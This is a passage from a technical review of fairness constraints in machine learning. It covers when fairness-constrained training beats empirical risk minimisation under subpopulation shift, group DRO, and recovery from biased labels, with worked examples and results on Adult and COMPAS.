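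The same reasoning works for any two models if we compare what each group gains or loses. Here the majority loses 12 points and the minority gains 8, so the minority has to outnumber the majority by more than 12 to 8 in the target population. For the same reason, model B beats model A once group 1 exceeds a sixth of the population.

The theorem requires ERM to do worse on the minority, but doesn't list this as an assumption. If ERM does better on the minority, as it does for women in the Adult data, the inequality reverses and the fair model beats ERM only when the majority's share of the target is above a threshold. With unlimited data, that threshold can't be below the majority's training share, because ERM has the lowest risk on the training mix. Exact risk parity then can't beat ERM on any target more balanced than the sample.

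A developer can estimate the threshold from held-out records, but the estimate is sensitive to errors in R1. With 100 held-out minority records, an error rate of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If R1 is off by that much and the other two rates are fixed, the threshold moves from 40% to about 22% or 51%, depending on the direction of the error.

Maity and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simulation in which the minority makes up 20% of the training data and a varying share of the target. The fair model is more accurate than ERM when the minority's target share is high and less accurate when it is low. According to their appendix, this run enforced demographic parity instead of risk parity, so it doesn't test the formula. A single crossing point would be expected anyway, because the difference in risk between two fixed models is a linear function of the target share.

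### When the best target model is itself fair

A fair model that beats standard training may still fall short of the best possible model. Maity and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 gives the condition under which constrained training recovers the best target model exactly. The theorem assumes unlimited data, group risks that stay the same between sample and target, and a model family that allows random choices between models. It also assumes that the best target model satisfies the fairness criterion, which means Δ_fair is zero.

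For risk parity, these assumptions are enough. Each fair model has the same risk on the training mix as on the target mix, so both mixes rank the fair models in the same order. If the best model for the target is fair, constrained training finds it, however rare group 1 is in the sample.

The premise that the best target model is fair is very demanding. In the linear model with equally noisy outcomes, it holds for risk parity only when the target is evenly split between the groups. If the noise variance is 1 in group 0 and 3 in group 1, with K = 1, it fails for every target mix. Maity and colleagues defend the premise by arguing that researchers who call for representative training data already assume it. Their argument seems too strong, since better data can reduce a group's errors without making them equal to another group's.

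Their theorem also covers criteria that compare people with the same true label, such as equalised odds. If a model satisfies equalised odds, its error rate on positives is the same in every group, and so is its error rate on negatives. Its overall risk depends on how common each label is, but not on the mix of groups within a label. Constrained training therefore recovers the best target model if the overall frequency of positives is the same in the sample and the target. The full theorem also allows that frequency to change, as long as the same fair model remains best.

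Subpopulation shift often changes the frequency of positives. In the 900/100 file, where the base rates are 50% and 20%, positives make up 47% of the sample and 35% of a target with equal group sizes. This change can make equalised odds harmful even when the best target model satisfies it. Suppose the family consists of three models and random mixtures of them.

| Model | Error on positives, groups 0 and 1 | Error on negatives, groups 0 and 1 | Sample risk | Target risk |
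|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 15%, 20% | 15%, 15% | 0.151 | 0.155 |
| E | 10%, 10% | 20%, 20% | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| F | 20%, 20% | 12%, 12% | 0.158 | 0.148 |

ERM selects D. Equalised odds excludes D and leaves E and F, and training then selects E because it makes fewer mistakes on the sample. The target risk rises from 0.155 to 0.165, although F is also fair and has the lowest target risk of all. Maity and colleagues make the same point with a drawing in which the possible group risks form a triangle and the fair models lie along one side. Constrained training picks the wrong end of that side, and ERM's corner is closer to the best corner.

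Maity and colleagues designed their main simulation to avoid this problem. Half the people in each group have a positive label, and the target population has equal numbers from both groups. The minority's share of the training data varies from 2% to 50%, and each person has two numerical features whose distribution depends on group and label. They trained both models with the reductions method, using a loose equalised odds limit for the baseline and a tight one for the fair model, so that both came from the same family.

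Over 100 runs, the fair model's target accuracy stayed almost constant as the minority's training share changed, and it beat the baseline until the training data were balanced. When the minority made up 2% of the training data, the baseline misclassified all of the minority's negatives and reached about 75% accuracy. In an example with a 20% minority share, the fair model was 3% more accurate on the target and 1% less accurate on data like the training sample. These results confirm the theory where its conditions hold, but provide little evidence about groups with different base rates. The simulation also lacks a reweighted baseline, an obvious comparison because the target shares were known.

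*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) reports a similar reversal for demographic parity. In a simulation, it trained classifiers with increasingly strong fairness terms and measured how well they ranked positives above negatives. Fairer models did worse on ordinary test data but better on test data from a simulated world where demographic parity holds naturally. Whether demographic parity holds naturally depends on the data within each group, not on the group proportions, so that world differs from the training data in a way that subpopulation shift rules out. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the premise matters than that a fairness penalty helps under subpopulation shift.

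### Is the gain an artefact?

Asiaee and Aryan attribute a fairness penalty's win over ERM under subpopulation shift to a badly weighted baseline. In one of their runs on Adult, a demographic parity penalty raised target accuracy from ERM's 74.8% to 76.2%, but shrinkage weighting reached 77.5%. They conclude that researchers should correct the group weights before measuring the price of fairness. Maity and colleagues take almost the opposite view, proposing better target performance as a statistical test of whether a fairness practice is effective. They report a gain on COMPAS as support.

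Asiaee and Aryan have the better argument on whether fairness itself improves accuracy. With unlimited data, correct labels and no regulariser, training at the target share gives the lowest target risk in the model family, so no penalty can beat it. A gain over ERM then shows only that the penalty happened to move the model in a useful direction. They also claim that explicit reweighting is always at least as good as a penalty, but their proof does not establish this, because with limited data the shrinkage weight minimises an upper bound on the risk, not the risk itself.

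Calling the gain an "artefact" can still mislead, because people in the target population benefit whatever its cause. On 1,000 people from the even target, model B makes 80 fewer mistakes than model A, whether a penalty or a reweighting selected it. The comparison with a corrected baseline matters for explaining the gain.

A more practical reply is that reweighting requires a target share, and a risk parity penalty doesn't. Even the cross-validation that chooses the shrinkage weight needs the share, because it scores each candidate by its target-weighted loss. Asiaee and Aryan expect the share to come from a census or a policy decision, and they list the need for it as a limitation. A hospital that sells its risk model to other hospitals may not know the target share.

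This reply works because a model with equal group risks has the same risk on every mix. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, build a general definition of fairness on this kind of stability. If a classifier accepts 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, its overall acceptance rate falls from 80% to 40% as group 1's share rises from zero to one. The largest possible change equals the demographic parity gap. Their guarantee therefore holds for every target mix, but for demographic parity it applies to the acceptance rate, and the error rate can still change with the mix. The argument for doing without a target share therefore favours risk parity over demographic parity.

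Risk can be stable but high, and a developer with a rough idea of the target share can often do better than risk parity. In the linear model with equal noise, exact risk parity gives the same model as reweighting to an even split. A developer who knows only that the target share is between 0.3 and 0.5 could set λ to 0.4, which limits the mismatch loss to 0.01K, whereas risk parity could lose up to 0.04K. The penalty's advantage is greatest when the developer knows almost nothing about the target, but worst-group training is also available in that case.

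### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) chooses the model whose highest group risk is as low as possible. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, explain that this also minimises the highest risk over all possible group mixes, because a weighted average of group risks never exceeds the largest one. Like risk parity, the method needs group labels for the training data but no target share. Asiaee and Aryan recommend it when the target mix is uncertain.

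With unlimited data, group DRO does at least as well as exact risk parity on every target mix. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) shows why. If a model has the same risk c in every group, its highest group risk is c. Group DRO minimizes the highest group risk, so its model has a risk of at most c in every group. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) adds that equalizing error rates generally requires raising some group's error without helping any other group, unless every group has the same lowest achievable error.

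The linear model with noise variances of 1 and 3 shows the difference. ERM's group risks there are 1.01 and 3.81.

| Training | R0 | R1 | Group 1's target share needed to beat ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact risk parity | 3.25 | 3.25 | above 80% |
| Group DRO | 2.00 | 3.00 | above 55% |
| Group DRO adjusted for noise | 1.25 | 3.25 | above 30% |

In this example, ordinary group DRO trains only for group 1, because group 1 has the higher risk even under the model that suits it best. The resulting model has lower risk in both groups than exact risk parity gives, but higher risk than ERM on a target with an even group mix. Słowik and Bottou (2021) warn about this failure in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*. If one group's images come from bad cameras, for instance, group DRO will make the model much worse for everyone else to make it slightly better on those images.

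Their remedy is to subtract from each group's risk the lowest risk that a model trained for that group alone could achieve, then minimise the largest remainder. In the example, the subtracted risks are 1 and 3, and the result is the same model as importance weighting for an even target. However, a developer with 100 records from group 1 can't estimate that group's lowest achievable risk very precisely.

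Group DRO can clearly beat ERM when neither group is much harder to predict than the other. In Słowik and Bottou's two-group illustration with a linear classifier, ERM was 97% accurate on the majority and 58% on the minority. Group DRO reached 83% and 82%, which raised the average accuracy across the two groups from 77.5% to 82.5%. The majority lost 14 points and the minority gained 24, so group DRO has the lower error whenever the minority makes up more than about 37% of the target population.

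The training procedure resembles reweighting, except that the algorithm sets the weights. In the version by Diana and colleagues, each round fits a model to the weighted groups and then raises the weights of groups with higher errors. The final model uses a random choice among the models from all the rounds. The weights never become negative, so the method, unlike a strong risk parity penalty, does not reward worse predictions for any group. Diana and colleagues also offer a softer version that minimises the average error subject to a cap on every group's error.

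Sagawa and colleagues prove that in convex problems, some fixed set of weights gives the same model as group DRO. They also construct a non-convex case in which no set of weights does this. Group DRO's model has a worst-case loss of 0.6 in that case, while every set of weights gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

The experiments compare group DRO with ERM and with sampling every group equally often. Each group combines a label with another attribute, such as the type of bird with the background in Waterbirds. In MultiNLI, the model has to judge whether the first sentence of a pair implies or contradicts the second. The average accuracies are for test data with the same group mix as the training data.

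| Dataset | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: equal sampling | Worst group: group DRO | Average: ERM | Average: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Group DRO lost 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy on the training mix and gained 11 to 41 points in the worst group. These gains suggest that it would beat standard training on targets where the worst group is common, but the results don't include accuracy on a specific new mix. The gains also depend on regularisation. With standard settings, the networks fitted nearly every training record, and ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA.

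Group DRO also has difficulty with small groups, because a low training loss on a few records may not carry over to new ones. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues added to each group's loss a term inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

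Developers without group labels can estimate the groups first, as Kim and colleagues did when they adapted TabPFN-3 with group DRO. Averaged across five tabular benchmarks, their method's worst-group accuracy was higher than that of the original model and the other robust methods they tested without true group labels.

Equalising risks can still be better than group DRO when the target lies outside the range of the training groups. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) shows this with coloured images of digits. Colour predicts the label better than shape in both training sets, but the relationship between colour and label reverses in the test set. A strong penalty on differences in risk made the model rely on shape, which raised its training risk and improved its test performance. Group DRO would have selected a weaker penalty, because that gave the lowest worst-case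 risk on the two training sets. Under subpopulation shift, however, every target is a mixture of the training groups, so equalising risks loses this advantage.

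## When the sample misrepresents outcomes inside a group

Reweighting by group can correct a loan file that has too few women, but not one that is missing the women who repaid, or one in which a biased clerk recorded women's repaid loans as defaults. Both faults make women's base rate of repayment too low, and giving every woman's record the same extra weight doesn't change that rate. A fairness criterion can help in these cases because it links the faulty records of one group to the sound records of the other.

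### A sample with most of one group's positives missing

Blum and Stangl study a simple model of both faults. Each group has its own best rule, and each rule accepts the same fraction p of its group. A person's true label contradicts the best rule with probability η, whatever the person's features, so the base rates are equal. Group 1 makes up a share r of the target population, and only its records are corrupted. Each of its positives stays in the sample with probability β, and each one that stays receives a negative label with probability ν.

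An example target population has 1,000 people, with r = 1/4, p = 1/2 and η = 0.2. Four fifths of group 1's positives are missing from the sample (β = 0.2), and the labels of the rest are correct (ν = 0).

| | Positives in population | Negatives in population | Positives in sample | Negatives in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, best rule accepts | 300 | 75 | 300 | 75 |
| Group 0, best rule rejects | 75 | 300 | 75 | 300 |
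| Group 1, best rule accepts | 100 | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| Group 1, best rule rejects | 25 | 100 | 5 | 100 |

The sample contains 0.20 negatives and 0.16 positives for each person in group 1 whom the best rule accepts, so ERM's model rejects the whole group. It makes 175 mistakes on the 900 remaining records, compared with 180 for the best rule. On the target population, it makes 275 mistakes, compared with 200 for the best rule.

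The classifier can use a separate rule for each group, which prevented any loss when only the group mix was wrong. This does not prevent a loss here, because the 25 negatives outnumber the 20 positives whatever weight the group gets.

Equal opportunity fixes the problem. The missing positives disappeared at random, so the best rule still has a true positive rate of 80% in both groups of the sample (300 of 375 and 20 of 25) and satisfies the criterion. A classifier that rejects all of group 1 has a true positive rate of zero there, so to satisfy the criterion it would have to reject all of group 0 as well. It would then make 400 mistakes on the sample, compared with 180 for the best rule.

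In general, the best rule beats rejecting everyone when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0.

In the example this is 0.45 − 0.01 = 0.44. On the sample, rejecting everyone loses 0.45 in group 0 and appears to gain 0.01 in group 1. Multiplying 0.44 by the 500 people the best rule accepts gives 220, the difference between 400 and 180.

Blum and Stangl's proof rules out every other classifier that satisfies equal opportunity. A classifier can depart from the best rule by rejecting people that rule accepts or by accepting people it rejects. If it does both in one group, undoing some of each keeps the true positive rate the same and reduces mistakes, so only one kind of departure needs to be considered. Equal opportunity then requires the departure to be equally large in both groups. The number of mistakes changes linearly with the size of the departure, so the minimum must be at one of the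 extremes, which are the best rule, rejecting everyone and accepting everyone.

The full theorem allows wrong labels and missing negatives too. If positives survive at rate β_POS and negatives at rate β_NEG, equal opportunity recovers the best rule when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β_POS − ηβ_NEG) > 0 and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β_NEG − η(1 − 2ν)β_POS) > 0.

The second line compares the best rule with accepting everyone. If group 1 is at most a quarter of the population and the noise is below 1/3, both conditions hold however many positives are missing or wrongly labelled, as long as some correctly labelled ones remain.

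When the first condition fails, the constraint makes predictions worse for group 0 too. Suppose the groups are equally large, η is 0.4 and only a tenth of group 1's positives survive. The sum is then −0.07, and training under equal opportunity rejects everyone. With p = 1/2, its error rate on the target is 50%, compared with 45% for ERM, which rejects only group 1.

### Which criteria recover from which fault

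Blum and Stangl compare three fairness criteria and a form of reweighting. "Yes" for a criterion means it recovers the best rule when the relevant inequalities hold.

| Method | Missing positives | Positives labelled negative | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Yes | No | No |
| Demographic parity | No | No | No |
| Reweighting positives in group 1 | Yes | Yes | No |

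Equalised odds fails when labels are wrong because some apparent false positives are really true positives. Suppose the sample of 1,000 is complete, but 40% of group 1's positives are labelled negative. The best rule accepts 65 of the 175 apparent negatives in group 1, and 40 of those 65 are mislabelled positives. Its apparent false positive rate is therefore 37% in group 1 but 20% in group 0, so equalised odds excludes the rule. Positives missing from the sample don't cause this problem, because they don't change the negatives.

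The best rule can fail demographic parity when positives are missing from the sample. In the sample with β = 0.2, the best rule accepts 375 of 750 people in group 0 (50%) but only 45 of 150 in group 1 (30%). This 20-point gap exists only because people whom the rule would accept are missing.

The table's "No" for demographic parity under wrong labels appears to be a mistake. Changing labels removes nobody from the sample, so the best rule still accepts half of each group and satisfies the criterion. With 40% of the positives mislabelled, the best rule makes 230 errors on the sample, while rejecting everyone would make 450. Demographic parity therefore recovers the best rule in this case, under the same inequalities as equal opportunity.

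A criterion that doesn't recover the best rule may still improve on ERM. The next table gives the target error rates in the two examples, assuming unlimited data and allowing random choices.

| Training | 80% of group 1's positives missing | 40% of group 1's positives labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Equal opportunity | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Equalised odds | 20.0% | 26.4% |
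| Demographic parity | 22.1% | 20.0% |

When positives are missing from the sample, demographic parity overcorrects and accepts 64% of group 1 instead of 50%, but this does less harm than rejecting the whole group. When labels are wrong, equalised odds applies the best rule in group 1 but adds mistakes in group 0 until the false positive rates match, which cancels most of the gain.

### Correcting the records directly

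A developer who knows which fault the sample has can correct it without a fairness criterion. If only a fifth of group 1's positives survive, giving each one a weight of 5 restores the true loss. The developer doesn't even need to know the survival rate. Because the model assumes equal base rates, they can raise the weight of group 1's positives until the group's weighted base rate matches group 0's. If 40% of the positives are mislabelled instead, this method gives a weight of 175/75, or about 2.3. Among the people in group 1 whom the best rule accepts, positives then outweigh negatives by 140 to 65, so ERM accepts these people too.

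Equalising outcome rates across groups, as Kamiran and Calders' reweighting does, is the right correction here because the rates in the sample are wrong. Under subpopulation shift, the sample's rates were correct and the reweighting distorted them.

Two faults in a sample can offset each other in the base rate, which hides both. Suppose group 1 has 800 people, of whom 200 are positive, the features determine the true labels, and group 0's base rate is also 25%. The sample mislabels 120 of the 200 positives and omits 480 of the 600 negatives. It then contains 80 apparent positives among 320 records, which is still 25%, so the reweighting changes nothing. But 120 of the 200 people who should be accepted have negative labels, so ERM rejects the whole group. Blum and Stangl use a similar example in which accepting or rejecting the true positives gives equal error on the sample. Equal opportunity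 recovers the best rule here as long as group 1 is less than five sixths of the population.

Explicit models of the fault can handle more complicated cases. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) write the suspected mechanism as a small program of probabilistic rules, one of which might be that 21% of creditworthy applicants from poor neighbourhoods are refused. A neural network predicts the true label, the program converts this prediction into the probability of the recorded label, and training compares that probability with the record. They report fairer predictions and better accuracy on unbiased labels. The method needs the error rates, either from domain knowledge or from a small set of records with both the biased and the correct label. Learning the rates and the classifier together doesn't work, because different combinations can fit the records equally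 well. Equal opportunity doesn't need error rates, but it requires other strong assumptions.

### From two scores to a whole range

In Blum and Stangl's model everyone has one of two scores, 1 − η or η. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, explain why this makes exact recovery possible. They follow the true score s of a person in group 1, which the sample turns into

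(1 − ν)β_POS s / (β_POS s + β_NEG(1 − s)).

This formula preserves the order of the scores, so a cut-off on the sample's scores matches some cut-off on the true ones. With β_POS = 0.2 and no other fault, ERM's usual cut-off of one half corresponds to a true score of 0.83. Nobody in the example has a true score above 0.8, so ERM rejects all of group 1. Equal opportunity lowers the cut-off in group 1 and raises it in group 0. Any cut-offs between 0.2 and 0.8 give the best rule, so the correction can be far from exact and still produce that rule.

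Their approach also proves that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient, which Blum and Stangl had noted more briefly. The inequalities are still sufficient if the noise varies from person to person up to a maximum of η, provided the base rates stay equal.

Real scores usually cover the whole range, which makes exact recovery of the best rule unlikely. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, again with r = 1/4 and four fifths of group 1's positives missing. Because the groups have identical score distributions, equal opportunity requires the same cut-off in both. The shared cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample is 0.56, but the best one for the target population is 0.50. Using 0.56 raises the target error rate by 0.3 percentage points, while ERM's cut-off of 0.83 for group 1 raises it by 2.8. Equal opportunity therefore avoids about nine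 tenths of ERM's added error.

Sharma and Deshpande give two exact results for arbitrary distributions. In one, the classifier may abstain for a fixed loss. If that loss is 0.2, the best policy is to abstain on scores between 0.2 and 0.8. If this policy satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides, and the usual inequalities hold with η = 0.2, then equal opportunity training on the faulty sample gives the same label as the policy in all of those cases. The guarantee doesn't cover cases where the policy abstains, which may be most of the population.

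The other result applies to any family of models. It requires that the best model satisfy equal opportunity, that base rates be equal, and that the model be robust, meaning that it remains the best after any small distortion of the scores up to a size ε. Two further inequalities limit the bias, and the survival rates must satisfy

(1 − ε)β_NEG ≤ β_POS ≤ (1 + ε)β_NEG.

With ε = 0.05, positives and negatives must be kept at almost the same rate. The theorem therefore allows extreme undersampling of group 1 as a whole, which is ordinary subpopulation shift, but very little selective loss of positives. The example with β_POS = 0.2 and no missing negatives would need ε of at least 0.8. The condition on labels is looser. With ε = 0.05, group 1 at a fifth of the population and no records missing, up to a quarter of the group's positives may have the wrong label.

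### Measuring parity on the right people

Sharma and Deshpande also derive necessary and sufficient conditions for demographic parity. Let s₊ be the fraction of positive labels in the sample among people in group 1 whom the best rule accepts, and s₋ the fraction among those it rejects. Their conditions can be rearranged to

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r(2s₊ − 1) > 0 and (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r(1 − 2s₋) > 0.

In the example with missing positives, s₊ is 20/45 and s₋ is 5/105, so both conditions hold easily. According to the theorem, demographic parity therefore recovers the best rule, even though that rule accepts 50% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 in the sample.

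In the rearranged form, group 1 has its full weight r, as if nobody were missing and only the labels had changed. This suggests that the theorem describes training in which each group's features keep their target distribution. In that setting, the best rule does accept half of each group. Deleting positives also changes the distribution of the features, which is why Blum and Stangl reach the opposite conclusion.

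Demographic parity doesn't depend on labels, so a developer who has unlabelled records from the target population can measure acceptance rates on those and use the faulty sample only for the loss. In the example, this would recover the best rule.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this idea on simulated data in which the true label was independent of the group. They compared an ordinary classifier with three parity methods: a penalty on the training sample, Kamiran and Calders' reweighting, and the same penalty on unlabelled data. They scored all four against the true labels using the F1 score, which accounts for both missed positives and false alarms.

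When wrong labels were the only fault, the fair classifiers beat the ordinary one, and their lead grew as label bias increased. The researchers then kept label bias at 20% and made positives increasingly rare in the protected group's training records. The penalty on the training sample and the reweighting both overcorrected and began to favour the protected group, which lowered their accuracy. The penalty on unlabelled data kept the acceptance rates almost equal and stayed more accurate than the ordinary classifier. These results match the calculations above, which also showed demographic parity succeeding when labels are wrong.

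Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, give a general reason for the contrast. Label bias changes the chance of a positive label at given features but not the distribution of features and groups. Selection by label multiplies the odds of a positive label by a constant for each group and also changes who is in the sample. They stress that a developer has to assume both a kind of bias and a fairness criterion that would hold in an unbiased world. Minimising violations of that criterion on the biased data may not undo the bias.

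### How realistic the premises are

Equal base rates are the most restrictive premise. If η = 0.2 and the best rule accepts half of group 0 but a fifth of group 1, its true positive rates are 80% and 50%, so it violates equal opportunity even when no records are missing. The premise matters less as noise falls, because with η = 0 the best rule accepts every positive in both groups. The premise serves the same purpose as the assumption that the best target model is fair in Maity and colleagues' recovery theorem.

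Recorded base rates often differ a lot between groups. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) lists them for eight combinations of dataset and group. The difference is 1 percentage point between men and women in NIH, a set of chest X-rays, 20 points between men and women in Adult, and 55 points between white and other groups in a dataset on crime. It is below 5 points only in the X-rays. These differences don't establish that the true rates differ, because biased records would also produce a difference. Blum and Stangl cite offences for which arrest rates differ sharply between groups while the underlying behaviour appears similar. A developer needs similar evidence from outside the dataset before relying on the theorem.

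Another premise is that the bias does not depend on features. Suppose the sample is missing only the 80 positives from the region that the best rule accepts, and includes all 25 positives elsewhere in group 1. The best rule then finds 20 of 45 positives, a true positive rate of 44%, and no longer satisfies equal opportunity. This could happen if a biased manager were harshest on the strongest candidates. Favier and colleagues also assume this independence, which they say simplifies the mathematics.

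The theorems also assume unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, measured how much data the recovery takes. They deleted varying fractions of the smaller group's positives from artificial data with r = 0.2 and η = 0.4, then trained a seven-parameter logistic regression on it under equalised odds. They checked how often the model's predictions matched those of the best rule on clean test data.

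| Training records | Average agreement with the best rule |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 300 records and 90% of the positives deleted, agreement in the smaller group was only about 64%. Even with 3,000 records, ordinary training did better when at most a fifth of the positives were missing. The experiment is hard because 40% of the labels contradict the best rule, and fewer records would be enough with cleaner data. The paper omits the −η term from Blum and Stangl's condition, but the chosen values also satisfy the correct version.

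The same simulation tested the other premises with 30,000 training records. Agreement in the smaller group fell to 42%, worse than guessing, when 40% of that group's positives were missing and the base rates were 80% and 50%. Agreement also fell when the two groups had different amounts of label noise, because the best rule then violates equalised odds. Removing records from the smaller group regardless of outcome did little harm until few were left. When 99% of its records were missing, agreement in that group was 69%.

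### How much damage each fault does

A fairness criterion can recover only what was lost to the fault in the sample, so the size of that loss matters. Ceccon and colleagues measured it by training models without a fairness term on damaged data and testing them on untouched data. In one set of experiments they removed random members of the disadvantaged group, and in another they changed some of its positive labels to negative. The table shows the gap in true positive rates between groups for logistic regression, or for a neural network on the X-rays. Its last column gives the probability that a model predicting group membership from the other features correctly ranks a random member of one group against a random member of the other.

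| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Undamaged | 80% of group removed | 20% of positives relabelled | All positives relabelled | Group predictable from other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| NIH chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| COMPAS, African Americans | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Folktables, non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

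In Adult, relabelling a fifth of the women's positive examples as negative did far more damage than removing four fifths of the women. The effect was largest where other features reveal the group, because a model can learn to reject a group only if it can identify its members. On COMPAS and Folktables, a set of US census records used here to predict employment, wrong labels for one group lowered the true positive rates of both groups. Blum and Stangl's analysis assumes that the classifier is given the group or can infer it, so it describes Adult and the X-rays better than COMPAS and Folktables.

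Ceccon and colleagues also conclude that when a fifth of the positives are relabelled, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. The evidence is weak. Leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of eight comparisons, but the change was more than twice its standard deviation in only one of those six, Adult by marital status.

### Recent tests of fairness methods on damaged data

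*Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) reports mixed results for two established fairness methods, FERM and FairBatch, on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, at two levels of label bias. At the lower level, ordinary training was 84.8% accurate, FERM 84.3% and FairBatch 80.3%. At the higher level, ordinary training was 77.0% accurate, FERM 78.0% and FairBatch 72.1%. FERM's small lead at the higher level fits the theory, since more bias leaves more accuracy to recover, but FairBatch was less accurate than ordinary training at both levels.

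Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, simulated a loan market with 16 combinations of group mix and penalty on one group's applications. The classifier with an equalised odds constraint ranked first for predictive performance in 14 of the 16 cases when classifiers learned from all the data at once, but in none when they learned from a stream of small batches. The approval labels include the penalty, so predicting them well doesn't show that a classifier finds qualified applicants. In the streaming comparison, the constrained classifier also used a different type of model from the baseline, so the constraint may not explain why it ranked lower there.

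*FairSelect* (2026) tested a wide range of methods on artificial and clinical data. Only a minority of single-method runs improved the fairness measures, and many had no effect or increased the disparities. Combining methods produced larger improvements on average. A criterion or method chosen without diagnosing the fault may therefore well have no effect.

### Treating similar people alike

Missing positives are a milder problem when the features determine the label (η = 0), because each person who remains in the sample has the right label for their features. This is covariate shift, and ERM still finds the best rule with unlimited data and a flexible enough model family. A less flexible family may not, for the same reason as with a wrong group mix.

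*Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along* (Mukherjee, Petersen and colleagues, 2022) shows that a different kind of fairness, called individual fairness, can help in this situation. It requires similar people to receive similar predictions, with similarity defined by a chosen measure of distance. For example, two biographies that differ only in names and pronouns should lead to the same predicted occupation. A model that has seen few female attorneys may treat "she" as evidence against that occupation, and the requirement prevents this.

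Their penalty takes pairs of people from the sample and the unlabelled target data. It adds up the squared differences between their predictions, with more weight on similar pairs. Write R(f) for this total under a model f, and f₀ for the true relationship between features and outcome. The main theorem gives the bound

target error of f ≤ C₁(sample error of f + λR(f)) + C₂R(f₀),

where both errors measure distance from f₀, λ is the strength of the penalty, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Intuitively, an accurate prediction for a man's biography carries over to a similar woman's biography if the model treats the two alike and their true occupations are alike. If similar people really have different outcomes, R(f₀) is large and the guarantee is weak. This is again only an upper bound, so experiments have to show whether the fair model beats ordinary training.

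Mukherjee and colleagues ran such experiments on two text datasets. In Bios, the model predicts occupations from biographies, and the table gives the accuracy for whichever gender it classifies less accurately, averaged over occupations. In Toxicity, the model detects abusive comments, and the table gives the share of harmless comments it correctly labels as harmless, averaged over the groups the comments mention. Balanced accuracy is measured on data like the training sample and weights each class equally.

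| Training | Bios: balanced accuracy | Bios: worse-served gender | Toxicity: balanced accuracy | Toxicity: harmless comments recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 77.9% | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| SenSeI | 84.3% | 80.2% | 79.1% | 83.5% |
| GLIF | 84.6% | 77.6% | 70.5% | 87.0% |

SenSeI searches for small changes to an input, such as a different pronoun, that alter the prediction most, and penalises the difference between the two predictions. It needs no data from the target population. On Bios, it gained 2.3 points for the worse-served gender without lowering balanced accuracy. The standard deviations over ten runs were 0.4 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that SenSeI would help on a target population where the worse-served gender is common.

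The Toxicity results are harder to interpret because a model can recognise more harmless comments by flagging fewer comments overall. Balanced accuracy fell for both methods. GLIF, which uses the penalty on similar pairs and unlabelled target data, lost 10 points, and its results varied widely between runs.

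## Tests on Adult and COMPAS

Maity and colleagues used the Adult and COMPAS datasets to compare a fairness method with ERM on a target population with a changed group mix, and so did Asiaee and Aryan. Their results seem to conflict. Equalised odds raised accuracy on the target in both datasets in the experiments by Maity and colleagues, but demographic parity lowered it by about 4 points in most of those by Asiaee and Aryan.

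### What the datasets contain

Adult comes from the March 1994 Current Population Survey, a US government survey of households. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated it to a public repository in 1996 as a machine learning benchmark. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) lists 48,842 records with 14 features, such as age, education and weekly working hours. Becker kept only people over 16 who reported some working hours and an income above a very low minimum. The label is positive if the person earned more than $50,000 a year.

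*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that 3,620 of the records have missing values. Many researchers drop these records, and *Fairness Constraints* (2015) gives the counts for the remaining 45,222.

| Group in Adult | Records | Earn more than $50,000 | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30,527 | 9,539 | 31.2% |
| Women | 14,695 | 1,669 | 11.4% |
| White | 38,903 | 10,207 | 26.2% |
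| All other races | 6,319 | 1,001 | 15.8% |

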